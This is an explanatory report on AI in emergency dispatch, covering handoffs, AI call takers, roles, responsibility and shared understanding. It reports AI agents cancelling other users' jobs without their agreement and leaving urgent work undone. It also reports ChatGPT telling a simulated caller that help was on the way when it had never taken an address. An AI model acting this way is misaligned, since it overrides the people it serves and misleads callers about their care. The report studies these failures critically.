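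Dispatchers decide whether to follow a prompt, and the department says it doesn't penalise anyone for ignoring one. In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later corrected this to 32%. Sayre, who co-authored the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent in how often they used the nurse line, but they did not.

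The 32% increase suggests that these prompts influenced dispatchers more than the Copenhagen alerts did. But Seattle had no randomised comparison, so other changes may have contributed. The increase also doesn't show how often dispatchers followed a prompt or whether they were right to do so. If some dispatchers accept most prompts and others ignore them, a caller's chance of getting an ambulance quickly depends partly on who answers.

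In Seattle, a dispatcher who wrongly accepts a prompt may delay help for someone who needs it, whereas in Copenhagen a dispatcher who wrongly accepted an alert sent too much help. Suppose one wrong diversion does as much harm as 50 correct ones do good. Prompts would then have to be right at least 98% of the time to be worth following without further questions. An AI that recommends less care therefore needs a much better record than one that recommends more before dispatchers defer to it.

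Dispatchers can't tell whether the software meets such a standard. The department had no figures to share on whether the software improves patients' outcomes, and nobody at the city tracks how long people wait when the nurses order an ambulance. Long waits can be dangerous. In 2022, before the prompts began, the department transferred a 71-year-old woman to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and was later found dead.

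City council members questioned the department about the system in September 2026. Beekman, in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, reports that the fire chief again stressed that dispatchers make the decision, and that officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the programme. The evaluators would need to find out how many of the patients the system diverted needed an ambulance, and how long they waited for one. They should also report results separately for callers with different accents and disabilities, since the city's technology officer warned of bias in 2019. Sayre has said the next step is to turn the system on for more serious calls.

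## What is lost when a case is handed between people and an AI?

A handoff transfers facts about the case, an interpretation of them, a list of unfinished tasks, and responsibility for what happens next. When the ambulance crew brings the daughter's father to hospital, the facts include when he collapsed and how many shocks he has had. The crew's interpretation might be that a blocked artery stopped his heart. The unfinished tasks may include a dose of adrenaline due in two minutes. Responsibility passes to a doctor when the doctor starts making the decisions.

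A handover can pass on any of these without the others. A doctor may take charge without learning that the adrenaline is due, or receive every measurement without learning what worried the crew. Researchers have mostly measured the transfer of facts because facts are the easiest part to count.

### Handoffs between people

*Information loss in emergency medical services handover of trauma patients* (Carter, Davis and colleagues, 2009) compared what ambulance crews told trauma teams with what hospital staff wrote down. Staff documented 72.9% of the key items that crews reported. They may have heard and used some of the undocumented items, but anyone who joined the case later had only the record. *Retention of information by emergency department staff at ambulance handover* (Talbot and Bleetman, 2007) tested memory instead. Staff accurately retained 56.6% of what crews told them.

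Losses accumulate when a case changes hands several times. If each of three handoffs kept 73% of the facts and nobody recovered the lost ones, 39% would remain. In practice, people recover some by asking the patient again or repeating an examination, but that takes time.

Structured formats are the usual remedy. MIST, common in trauma care, covers the mechanism of injury, the injuries, the patient's signs and the treatment so far. When Talbot and Bleetman had crews use a version of it, staff retained 49.2% of the information, slightly less than before. The evidence for SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) is mixed. *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) covers 11 studies that reported 26 patient outcomes. Eight outcomes improved significantly, and the studies reported improvement in another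 11 without a statistical test.

The best results come from the I-PASS handoff program, which covers illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, and situation awareness with contingency plans. It ends with a synthesis, in which the receiver restates the case. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports on 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after trainee doctors in paediatrics adopted I-PASS. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, while handoffs took no longer than before.

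The hospitals also introduced training, supervision and a written handoff document, and there was no comparison group, so the results can't be credited to the format alone. The handoffs were also shift changes on hospital wards, where doctors had a couple of minutes for each patient. Still, unlike MIST, I-PASS includes what remains to be done, what might go wrong, and a check that the receiver has understood.

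### From the emergency call to the hospital

By the time a crew reaches the hospital, the case has changed hands at least twice. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American paramedics and emergency medical technicians about their work and what they wanted from AI. Nineteen had learned to expect information to degrade on its way to them, and some compared the process to the game of telephone.

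Some of the loss starts with the caller, who may be panicking or mistaken. Dispatch categories then remove detail. One technician said that any injury, from a hurt toe to an amputation, arrived as "injury major". The same technician said that several patients reported to have abdominal pain had turned out to be in cardiac arrest. Another said they heard over the radio that a patient was unresponsive, then seconds later read a note about seizures, so the crew had to prepare for both while driving.

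At the hospital, crews rely heavily on memory. A paramedic told the researchers that crews had to keep in working memory how they found the patient, what they had done and why someone had called, while other information kept coming in. Hou and colleagues cite a simulation in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions but communicated less well and recalled less of the case. This finding supports giving the handoff a rehearsed structure too.

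Hospital staff can also receive the facts and miss their importance. One paramedic described arriving with a patient and being told "waiting room", either because the staff weren't listening or because the report hadn't conveyed how serious the case was. In another case, a clinician at a remote scene wanted a helicopter but had to relay the findings through someone else, and the paramedic on the way, who had not seen the patient, refused the request.

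These interviews show that crews protect themselves from poor information by distrusting what they hear and reassessing every patient. A fluent AI summary could weaken that habit if it makes such information look reliable. The interviews can't show how often information goes missing, because all the participants were describing events from memory and twelve of them were basic-level technicians with an average of about two and a half years' experience.

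### When an automated call taker passes on a call

New Orleans uses AI on its emergency line for one kind of call. According to the Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the AI answers only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of an already reported crash. It asks whether the caller is reporting that crash. Any answer except "yes", in any language, sends the caller back to the queue for a person. The AI tells callers who say yes that the centre knows about the crash, and that they should stay on the line if they are involved or have more information.

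The system addresses a real problem. The district's director, Karl Fasold, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each crash brings 20 or more calls. *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*, a case study by Carbyne, which sells the software, reports that the system triaged more than 3,500 events in 90 days. Fasold estimates in Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* that call takers gain at least two hours a day.

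The person who takes over seems to receive little from the AI. The district describes a log entry, the usual call data and an audio recording, but no summary for the call taker. The missing summary matters little if the caller said only "no", but a caller who says "No, my father has collapsed" has told the AI the most important fact in the case. The district describes returning such callers to the queue and doesn't mention giving them priority. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) reports that they go back to a human dispatcher immediately, but the AI answers only when no dispatcher is free, so they may still have to wait.

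Information can also be lost when a caller says yes and hangs up. A caller who saw a passenger trapped in the car may assume that the centre knows about the passenger as well as the crash. Government Technology reports that the system doesn't explicitly tell callers they are speaking to AI, although the voice is obviously not human. A caller who doesn't realise this may believe that a person has heard and understood them.

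On 1 January 2025, a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans. Fasold says that the AI answered the first two 911 calls before routing them to a person, and that the incident was classified as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. It is unclear how much the AI contributed to that classification. Callers who saw a vehicle hit people and keep going might have given a human call taker the same impression. But when the AI asks callers about a known crash, they may describe what they see as a crash, so the person who takes over needs to know that the AI asked.

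Fasold told Axios that a mistake on a non-emergency line is an inconvenience, whereas one on the 911 line could kill someone. But non-emergency lines also receive some emergencies, so the AI there has to recognise when to hand over. Westcomm (2026), a regional dispatch centre in Massachusetts, said in the minutes of an April meeting that its planned system will transfer a call if it detects an emergency, if the caller becomes frustrated or asks for a person, or if it repeatedly fails to understand. Dispatchers will get the caller's details and a transcript. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported in late August that the centre was planning a phased rollout.

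A transcript preserves more than a summary, but it is slow to use. At ordinary speeds of speech and reading, a dispatcher needs more than a minute to read a two-minute conversation. Most dispatchers with a distressed caller on the line would probably ask them to start again. At Westcomm, staff will also have to transfer transcripts by hand into the older of the centre's two dispatch systems, while the newer one will receive them automatically.

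Other centres use similar triggers. In Salem, Oregon, callers reach a person by saying "dispatcher" three times, and the sound of a gunshot transfers them at once, according to OPB's *Have a non-emergency?* (2026). The Tri-City Herald (2026) reports that a system in Washington State listens for trigger words, frustration or anxiety, and tells callers before it transfers them. These triggers work best for people who sound distressed or know what to ask for, and may miss a man who calmly mentions that his arm has felt heavy since breakfast.

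If the AI mistakes an emergency for a routine request, there may be no handoff at all. *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* (emergency call centres), a case study of Arlington County, describes software that compares callers' words with lists of phrases for each type of request. Calls that it handles successfully end without reaching a call taker. Staff who review only the transferred calls would never find the emergencies that the software missed. Centres therefore need to check a sample of the calls that the AI closed by itself and find out whether any of those callers later rang 911.

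### When an AI writes the note

Participants in Hou and colleagues' study suggested that AI could, among other tasks, transcribe speech, record when each action happened and draft reports. The crew would then have less to remember. Ten of the 25 participants also worried that inaccurate data, or mistakes in entering it, would cause errors later.

The closest evidence comes from hospitals. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency department visits from physicians' notes. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors; 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% included something the notes didn't support, and 47% left out clinically relevant information. Inaccurate and invented statements were most common in the plan, which lists what the next clinician still has to do.

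Physicians' notes have errors too, so AI-written notes should be compared with them. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), Hartman, Zhang and colleagues had clinicians rate both kinds of notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. On a five-point scale, AI-written notes averaged 4.04 for usefulness and physicians' notes averaged 4.36. For safety, the averages were 4.06 and 4.50. The clinicians judged none of the AI's notes to be a critical safety risk.

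Current models are much stronger than the ones in these studies and probably make fewer errors on the same records. But ambulance recordings are harder to work from than physicians' notes, because they include sirens and several people talking at once, and can miss actions that nobody mentions. Neither study shows how accurate a note from such a recording would be.

Even a low omission rate can leave many notes incomplete. Suppose a case has ten essential facts and the AI includes each one 98% of the time. If its omissions are independent, about 18% of notes will lack at least one fact. The receiver may catch a false statement by looking at the patient, but nothing in the note shows that an allergy was left out. An AI that writes handoff notes should therefore have a list of essential items and mark any it couldn't find, for example with "allergies: not asked".

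Someone from the crew also has to check the draft while they still remember the case, which is easier if each statement links to the relevant moment in the recording. A paramedic who only approves a draft may reach the bedside less ready to explain the case, because choosing what to write requires deciding what the case means. Crews can reduce that risk by giving the spoken handoff themselves and using the AI's note for times, doses and measurements.

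### When an AI hands back control

An AI may also return a task to a person halfway through, for instance when software coaching a caller through chest compressions can no longer interpret what she says. The dispatcher then has to work out what has happened before helping her. Hou and colleagues cite research showing that people monitoring an automated system detect failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves, which researchers call the "out-of-the-loop" problem.

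Driving research gives some idea of how long it takes to rebuild situation awareness. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Their placement of the cars stopped improving once clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of speed, which drivers need to predict what will happen next, were still improving at 20 seconds.

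Those participants had nothing else to do and could see the whole scene. A dispatcher may have to leave another call and work out what is happening in a kitchen from a few words on a screen. Suppose the dispatcher takes 3 seconds to notice the request for help, 20 to understand the situation and 5 to begin giving instructions. If the AI stops coaching when it asks for help, the daughter gets no guidance for 28 seconds, long enough for about 50 compressions. If it keeps counting until the dispatcher takes over, she can continue compressions throughout.

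An AI should ask for help before it reaches its limit, and continue any part of the task it can still do safely. Pilots avoid gaps in control by announcing who has it and having the other pilot confirm. Similarly, a dispatcher could take over by saying "I have the call", and the AI would then stop speaking.

This doesn't help if the AI fails without warning. Participants in Hou and colleagues' study expected connections to drop in rural areas, and one predicted that crews would never use a device again after that happened. Hou and colleagues recommend that essential functions work offline. Services can also store the timeline separately from the AI, so that the dispatcher still has the record if the AI fails.

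### When records outlast their meaning

Even a complete and accurate record can mislead the next person if the situation has since changed. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams*, by Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research, calls the solution *coordination continuity*, the extent to which collaborators sustain a workable basis for acting together as the work progresses. A goal or plan can stay in a file long after people have stopped following it, and an AI that retrieves the file may still act on it.

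Lindley and colleagues distinguish a record from its current status, such as whether a plan is out of date and which members accept or oppose it. They describe a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding, acts on it, finds that members' understandings diverge as circumstances change, and has to rebuild. Rebuilding matters most when someone is about to rely on a record of uncertain status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Handoffs are among their clearest examples.

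The idea comes from two studies of research teams, with four and seven participants, and the authors' experience of working with AI agents. In a scientific team, shared code and analyses often showed what someone had done but not why. The team partly dealt with this by having an AI ask structured questions one at a time. One question got three different answers from three members. In the other team, people thought they were pursuing the same objective but interpreted its priorities differently, and often didn't find out until their next meeting.

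These were small studies of office and research work, and nobody has tested the framework in an emergency. Research teams can also spend an hour rebuilding their understanding, which an ambulance crew can't. But emergency records can go out of date even faster. Suppose the AI has sent the crew a note to use the back door, and then a neighbour unlocks the front. The note still accurately records what the daughter said, but following it would now take the crew the long way round. The AI needs to withdraw the note and tell the crew why, because just adding a second note about the front door would leave them with two instructions and no way to tell which to follow.

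### Handing over the cardiac arrest call

Suppose the daughter had called the non-emergency line by mistake and an AI had answered. She says that her father has collapsed, won't wake up and is gasping. The AI should stop its routine questions, alert a dispatcher ahead of any waiting calls and tell her that a person is joining. It also asks her to put the phone on speaker. The dispatcher's screen shows the most urgent information first:

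| Part of the handoff | What the dispatcher sees |
|---|---|
| Next action | "Start compressions" |
| Interpretation and reason | "Possible cardiac arrest: not awake, gasping" |
| Facts, with their source | "Daughter saw collapse about 14:02" |
| What is uncertain | "Address is 15 or 50 Mill Lane" |
| Unfinished tasks | "No ambulance sent" |
| Responsibility | "AI has caller until you accept" |

The dispatcher can read this in about ten seconds and open the transcript later if needed. "I have the call," the dispatcher says, and the AI stops talking to the daughter. The dispatcher asks her again about her father's breathing and the house number, since a mistake about either could be fatal, but doesn't make her repeat the rest. Once the dispatcher sends an ambulance, the AI replaces "No ambulance sent" with the time the ambulance left, so that a colleague who joins the call won't send another.

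When the crew takes over the compressions, the AI adds their treatment to the same timeline. On the way to hospital, it drafts a note with the time of each shock and dose, and marks the time of collapse as the daughter's estimate. The paramedic corrects one dose and adds that the man had complained of chest pain the evening before, which the daughter mentioned in the kitchen after the call ended. At the bedside, the paramedic tells the doctor what the crew thinks caused the arrest and that the next adrenaline is due in two minutes. The doctor repeats the time of the dose and takes charge.

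## When does an AI teammate make roles and authority unclear?

When the AI handed over the call from Mill Lane, the dispatcher's screen showed who was handling the caller and that no ambulance had left. Without that display, the dispatcher might have assumed that because the AI could take a call, it could also send help. An AI's job is harder to guess than a paramedic's, which people can guess from the uniform, because it depends on how each service sets up the AI and an update can change it overnight.

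Confusion about roles takes several forms, and they don't all feel like confusion to the people involved:

| Problem | Example | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Members don't know who does a task | The crew can't tell whether to ask the AI or the dispatcher how to get in | Time spent asking |
| Two parties do it | The AI and the dispatcher each request a second ambulance | One ambulance fewer for the next patient |
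| Nobody does it | The AI drafts the request and waits for approval, while the dispatcher thinks it has sent it | The patient goes without |
| Members follow the wrong party | The daughter keeps obeying the AI after the dispatcher has joined the call | A correction comes too late |

People who don't know who is responsible can ask, but a dispatcher who wrongly believes that the AI has requested an ambulance has no reason to, and neither does a caller who trusts bad instructions.

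### How incident command keeps roles clear

Emergency services had to make roles and authority clear among people long before they used AI. American fire services developed the *incident command system* in the 1970s, after large wildfires in which separate agencies had trouble working together. One incident commander has overall responsibility. As the incident grows, the commander appoints people to named roles, such as operations (fighting the fire), planning (tracking the situation and preparing for what comes next) and logistics (getting supplies). Each person reports to one supervisor, so nobody receives conflicting orders. The commander keeps any role they haven't assigned, so fewer tasks are left with nobody responsible for them.

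Command changes hands explicitly. The first officer to arrive takes command and announces it over the radio. A more senior officer who arrives later becomes commander only after the two go through a briefing, and everyone hears about the change.

At large incidents, several officers may share the commander's work. Fire Engineering, an American trade publication, warns that such a command team is not management by committee. It also does not allow officers to "freelance", or to pass parts of the commander's responsibility to others without being accountable for the decisions.

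This structure leaves room to improvise. Commanders add and remove roles as the incident changes, and people switch between them. A junior firefighter who knows the chemicals in a burning warehouse may in practice decide how to deal with them, while the formal ranks stay the same. Crews can also depart from normal procedure if they serve the commander's aims, don't endanger others and report what they are doing. A crew that finds a dry hydrant might pump water from a swimming pool, but other crews need to know that the hydrant is dry.

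Like a human responder, an AI can have a named role and a supervisor. But the same product may take calls, write notes for crews and recommend a hospital. If a paramedic hears that a message to take the patient elsewhere came from "the AI", the paramedic can't tell which function produced it or who supervises that function. Services could name each function separately, as they already do with people on the radio. They also need to decide who takes back each task when the software fails.

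### When an AI leads a first aider

Experiments in which an AI leads are rare. Hughes and Habli reviewed 54 experiments. AI managed others in only two of them and advised others in 32, while people managed others in 20. *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response* (Grace, Son and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which an AI took charge of people with no first aid training.

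Each of the 25 participants entered a cubicle and found a mannequin with a deep shoulder wound. A research assistant outside pumped fake blood through it. A phone rang, and ChatGPT answered as a 911 call taker. Participants didn't know beforehand what the emergency would be, and had no other help.

In one experiment, ChatGPT gave at least one command in 74% of its turns and asked a question in 62%. The participants never gave it a command. Almost all of their turns contained a statement, usually an answer to ChatGPT's last question, and only 11% contained a question. The researchers largely created this division by instructing ChatGPT to be "authoritative" and to ask a question every time it spoke. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people and AI would settle into these roles on their own.

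Trained evaluators scored the first aid from 1 to 5, based on whether participants found the wound, covered it with cloth or gauze, pressed firmly and kept pressing. Only five people scored 3 or more. Eleven scored 2 and nine scored 1.

ChatGPT's instructions were inconsistent. It told 96% of participants to apply pressure and 92% to use a cloth, but only 72% to maintain the pressure and fewer than half to assess the bleeding. It mentioned a tourniquet to a fifth of them, although a tourniquet can't be tightened around a shoulder.

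Poor instructions explain only part of the failure, however, because successful and unsuccessful participants heard much the same advice. Of the 20 who did badly, 95% had been told to press on the wound and 95% to use a cloth. Both parties had clear roles, but neither could check the work, because ChatGPT couldn't see it and a novice may not know how hard "firm" is.

One conversation that Grace and colleagues reproduce shows other gaps. ChatGPT asked whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and the participant answered "No". ChatGPT moved on to the wound without finding out which of the two she meant. When she reported that the bleeding hadn't slowed, it told her to continue. It later told her that emergency services were on the way, although it had never asked for an address, and then said goodbye. The participant said afterwards that it "gave good advice", but a real caller might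 have waited for an ambulance that nobody had sent.

Participants did not need good results to trust the AI. On a scale from 5 to 25, average trust was 18.0 among the five successful participants and 18.6 among the others. The only person with a perfect first aid score rated the AI 14, one of the lowest ratings, while the only person to rate it 25 scored 1 for first aid. With only five people in the successful group, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate link between trust and performance.

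Grace and colleagues conclude that people tend to defer to an AI that directs them in a setting like a 911 call. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group with a human call taker, whom participants might have trusted just as readily. Callers are supposed to follow the call taker, so putting ChatGPT in that role gave it authority that its performance didn't justify.

Participants did better when more of ChatGPT's turns contained commands (a correlation of 0.52) or statements (0.43). These results need replication, because the researchers tested many relationships in a small sample. The paper also gives the same two correlations for other pairs of variables, which suggests a copying error.

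The researchers recommend live feedback on performance and more flexible roles. For example, the AI could ask, "Do you want me to take the lead now?" That question might suit an off-duty nurse, but it is of little use to a caller who has both hands on a wound and no idea what to do. For such callers, the AI could instead bring in a dispatcher whenever an instruction doesn't have the expected effect.

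The model in this experiment is long out of date, and newer systems give much better instructions, at least for CPR. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports that, on 12 recorded emergency calls, ChatCPR covered 100% of the basic steps and 99% of the more advanced ones, compared with 85% and 63% for the dispatchers. In simulated emergencies, six general-purpose models averaged 90% on the basic steps and 70% on the advanced ones. *DispatchMAS* (2025) describes a language-model dispatcher that follows standard dispatch protocols, which should make its instructions more consistent.

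These results don't show how well people carry out the instructions, because no bystander acted on ChatCPR's instructions and the callers in *DispatchMAS* are language models. Most participants in the mannequin experiment failed despite hearing the most important instructions, so a new test should score what people physically do.

### When every agent leaves the job to another

An AI teammate can take too much authority, but AI agents can also leave important work undone when nobody is in charge. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found this in teams made up only of AI agents. Each agent acted for a different simulated user, and all the users needed a share of the same limited resource.

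One test simulated teams of 4 to 16 researchers, each with an agent. The agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs, and no agent was responsible for deciding which jobs mattered most. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, but the number of active agents rose from about three to four. The jobs and budgets also differed between team sizes, which may account for some of the decline.

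GPT and Qwen agents instead overstepped by cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs without those users' agreement, about four to seven times per run. Claude Opus 5 never did this. The group usually got better results in runs with such interference. An AI that diverted ambulances without agreement might likewise save more patients overall, but a crew that didn't know about the change would be waiting for help that wasn't coming. The firefighters' rule about reporting improvisations would apply here too.

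A single agent working for all the users did much better than a team. With Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for teams whose agents could message one another. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every size, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent.

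A leader may not be necessary if everyone knows the priorities. In a related test, agents had to get software fixes approved before a deadline. Opus 5 agents did about as well when they all knew the order of priority as when they also had a leader. Emergency services similarly use triage categories so that crews who have never met can agree on which patient goes first.

The clinic test is closer to emergency work. Urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic, and a separate agent handled each one and had to move someone's routine appointment to make room. In half of the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. In those scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70% of urgent patients, compared with 85% for a single agent handling everyone.

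These teams often missed urgent cases for reasons other than a lack of information. In 80% of the missed cases, some agent had every fact about the urgency by the end of the run. In 57%, the agent that last acted for the patient had all the facts. The agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of displacing a routine one. Across the clinic runs that Paliskara and colleagues could compare directly, Opus 5 teams succeeded less often when agents could message each other (69.5%) than when they could not (81.0%), although both kinds of team could read shared patient notes.

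Explicit instructions worked much better. The researchers told every agent not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on relevant facts even if they came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both improved rates were higher than the single agent's, but the single agent didn't have these instructions.

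Appointing a leader doesn't help if the leader acts on old information. When AI agents arranged group meals and trips, allowing only the leader to place the order made almost no difference. Agents often placed the order before an important message had reached them. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers just reran them. An AI with permission to send or recall ambulances could have a similar check, as long as a backlog of minor messages couldn't delay an urgent dispatch.

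These percentages don't carry over to human teams. Dispatchers and paramedics have professional duties and usually a common goal, whereas the agents had different users with competing needs. People in groups also sometimes leave a problem for someone else, but the agents may have stayed idle for other reasons. The closest parallel in emergency work would be several hospitals or ambulance services, each with its own AI, competing for the same helicopter. They would need to agree beforehand on who ranks the requests. Within a single team, the clinic result suggests assigning someone to act on information when it is shared, because a note that reads "possible stroke" could go to six people without any of them calling the hospital.

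### Which decisions would firefighters hand over?

Beuker, Mioch and Neerincx (2021), in *Team Design Patterns for Participatory Development of First Response Human-Agent Teaming*, asked 19 firefighters with leading roles and an average of 21 years' experience how much authority an AI agent should have during a chemical leak. In an online survey, the firefighters worked through a train accident with a chlorine spill and an industrial leak of sulphur dioxide. An "informing" agent showed them where the gas was going, and an "advising" agent also recommended actions. They then saw how a "deciding" agent, which acts on its own, would have handled three of the decisions.

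Their answers depended on the decision. Fourteen of the 19 would let the agent warn team members inside the danger zone without asking, but the same number wanted it only to advise on whether to alert the public. They were more divided on where to send the teams that measure gas concentrations, though advice was again the most popular choice.

Beuker and colleagues suggest that firefighters gave up control more readily when a decision had less effect on public safety. The consequences of a mistake may also have mattered. Warning a crew needlessly wastes a few minutes, but warning them too late could kill them. A false public alarm could send thousands of people onto the roads and make them less likely to act on the next one.

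Expertise may have influenced the answers too. The 11 hazardous materials officers followed the agent's advice 67% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the eight commanders and policy makers. Five of the 11 officers and one of the other eight participants rejected its advice to alert the public. A gap that size could easily arise by chance in such a small group, but specialists may have good reasons to disagree with the AI.

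The survey recorded which arrangement the firefighters preferred, but did not test whether it led to better decisions. The firefighters were under no real pressure. They also never worked through an incident with the decision-making agent, so some might change their minds after seeing it make a mistake or save time.

Because preferences varied, Beuker and colleagues recommend an agent that adapts to the person and the decision. They plan to govern how it adapts through *work agreements*, which specify preferences, obligations and prohibitions. An agreement might let the AI warn crews on its own but require the commander's approval for a public alert.

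An AI that adapts to each commander can confuse crews when command changes hands at a large incident. If one commander lets the AI reassign measurement teams and the next lets it only make suggestions, the teams may wait for orders that the AI is no longer allowed to give. Services could avoid this by setting the AI's permissions for each role rather than for each person. If they let commanders change the settings, the briefing at the transfer of command should cover the current settings, and crews should hear about any change that affects their orders.

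### Who answers for the outcome?

When an AI only advises, a person still formally makes the decision. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that organisational rules can give a machine's output authority, even though the machine doesn't hold authority as a person in a role does. For instance, a dispatch centre might require dispatchers to explain in writing why they overruled the software, but not why they followed it. Dispatchers could still disagree, but agreeing would be easier and safer for their careers.

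*Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) warns that leaders may still assume that humans are exercising judgement after the decisive influence has moved elsewhere. A service could check for this by measuring how often dispatchers overrule the AI when it is wrong. If they almost never do, their approval does little to protect against its errors.

When it is unclear whether a person or an AI teammate caused a mistake, the person may still get the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. The researchers described a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, without making clear which member had caused it. Participants assigned more responsibility to a human member whose teammate was an AI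 than to one whose teammate was another person. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale.

Participants who imagined being the human member also held themselves more responsible when their teammate was an AI. In one experiment, they rated their own responsibility at 47.8 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. They saw the AI as less autonomous, which Nyilasy and colleagues think explains the effect. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, and participants read about a bank, which is very different from losing a patient. But the results suggest that dispatchers could blame themselves, and be blamed by others, for mistakes they had little chance of preventing.

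It is fairer to hold people responsible only for problems they could have known about and had the time and power to address. If an AI advises a dispatcher and shows its reasons, the dispatcher should answer for how they used that advice. The service should answer for the alert threshold and the training. Some dispatchers in Copenhagen ignored correct alerts, but it would be unfair to blame them if the software had given them no way to distinguish those alerts from the many false ones.

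When an AI acts by itself, a human supervisor may be responsible in name only. Suppose an AI sends notes to ambulance crews unless the dispatcher cancels them within five seconds. A dispatcher who is counting chest compressions aloud for a caller can't read each note in that time. Whoever decided that the AI could send notes this way should be responsible for any that are wrong.

Supervision is harder still when the AI handles whole calls. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026) reports that an AI call taker in Lake County has handled more than 35,000 calls within months. At two minutes per call, a supervisor would need nearly 1,200 hours to review them all. No supervisor can reasonably be responsible for every conversation, but the centre's managers can be responsible for which calls they gave to the AI and how they check its work.

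Many centres divide calls between AI and human staff by phone number. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* reports that the county's emergency centre planned to launch an AI assistant for routine non-emergency calls on 4 December 2026, with trained dispatchers continuing to answer 911. This makes clear who answers each line, but not who is responsible if someone reports an emergency on the non-emergency line and the AI fails to transfer the call.

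An untrained bystander led by an AI has very little basis for judging its instructions. If a 911 centre provides the AI, the centre is the obvious party to hold responsible for bad advice. When someone asks a general-purpose chatbot for help, no centre is involved, and an ambulance may not be on the way. Mike Hogarth, who worked on ChatCPR, told UC San Diego that bystanders in the United States have strong legal protection when they perform CPR. How that protection extends to CPR guided by an AI is unresolved.

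## Can measures of shared understanding show that a human-AI team is aligned?

A dispatch centre that is responsible for an AI teammate needs evidence, before the AI works on real calls, that it will do what the team intends. *Team alignment* is the degree to which an AI acts in line with the goals, limits and role its human team intends, even when another course would be easier. Measures of shared understanding can provide part of that evidence, because a team whose members misunderstand each other is unlikely to be aligned. But people and an AI can agree on something false, or agree in words and then act differently.

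Some writers use "alignment" to mean agreement. *Communication to Completion* (2025), which simulates AI agents doing software work, calculates an "Alignment Factor" as a stand-in for a shared mental model. The factor changes as the agents communicate, and a higher value makes them work more efficiently in the simulation. The factor tracks shared context, so agents could score highly while pursuing a goal their users would reject.

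### Facts, roles and goals

In the Mill Lane call, the dispatcher and the AI might agree on a fact (the man is in cardiac arrest) and on a role (the dispatcher requests any second ambulance). They could still disagree about goals, such as whether taking the next call quickly matters more than confirming the address.

| Agreement on | A question that tests it | Existing measures | What these can miss |
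|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | "Which house is the crew going to?" | Questions during a paused simulation; software that finds discrepancies in talk | Facts that nobody asks about or mentions |
| Roles | "Who requests a second ambulance?" | Card sorts; questions about who does what | Whether members keep to their roles when busy |
| Goals | "Would you delay the crew to confirm the address?" | Few: spoken accounts of goals; programs that infer plans from actions | Which goal wins when two conflict |

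Existing measures cover facts best. Relatedness ratings and concept maps show how people think a task works, but not what they would give up to do it well. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz also object that earlier methods assess overall similarity without separating kinds of mismatch. A team whose members agree about nine facts but disagree about the only goal on the list could still score 0.9, so evaluators should score facts, roles and goals separately.

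Questions about goals need to include a trade-off. Everyone on an ambulance call, including the AI, will give saving the patient as the goal, but their answers may differ on whether to send the only free ambulance to an address that could be wrong.

### What the measures are good for

These measures can expose a mismatch before it hurts anyone. In the simulated heart operations, the program that inferred plans from actions detected about three-quarters of the trainees' wrong plans before they could give the drug. A dispatch centre can run a simpler check before launch by asking both the dispatchers and the AI who requests a second ambulance. If each names the other, the centre has found a potentially fatal gap.

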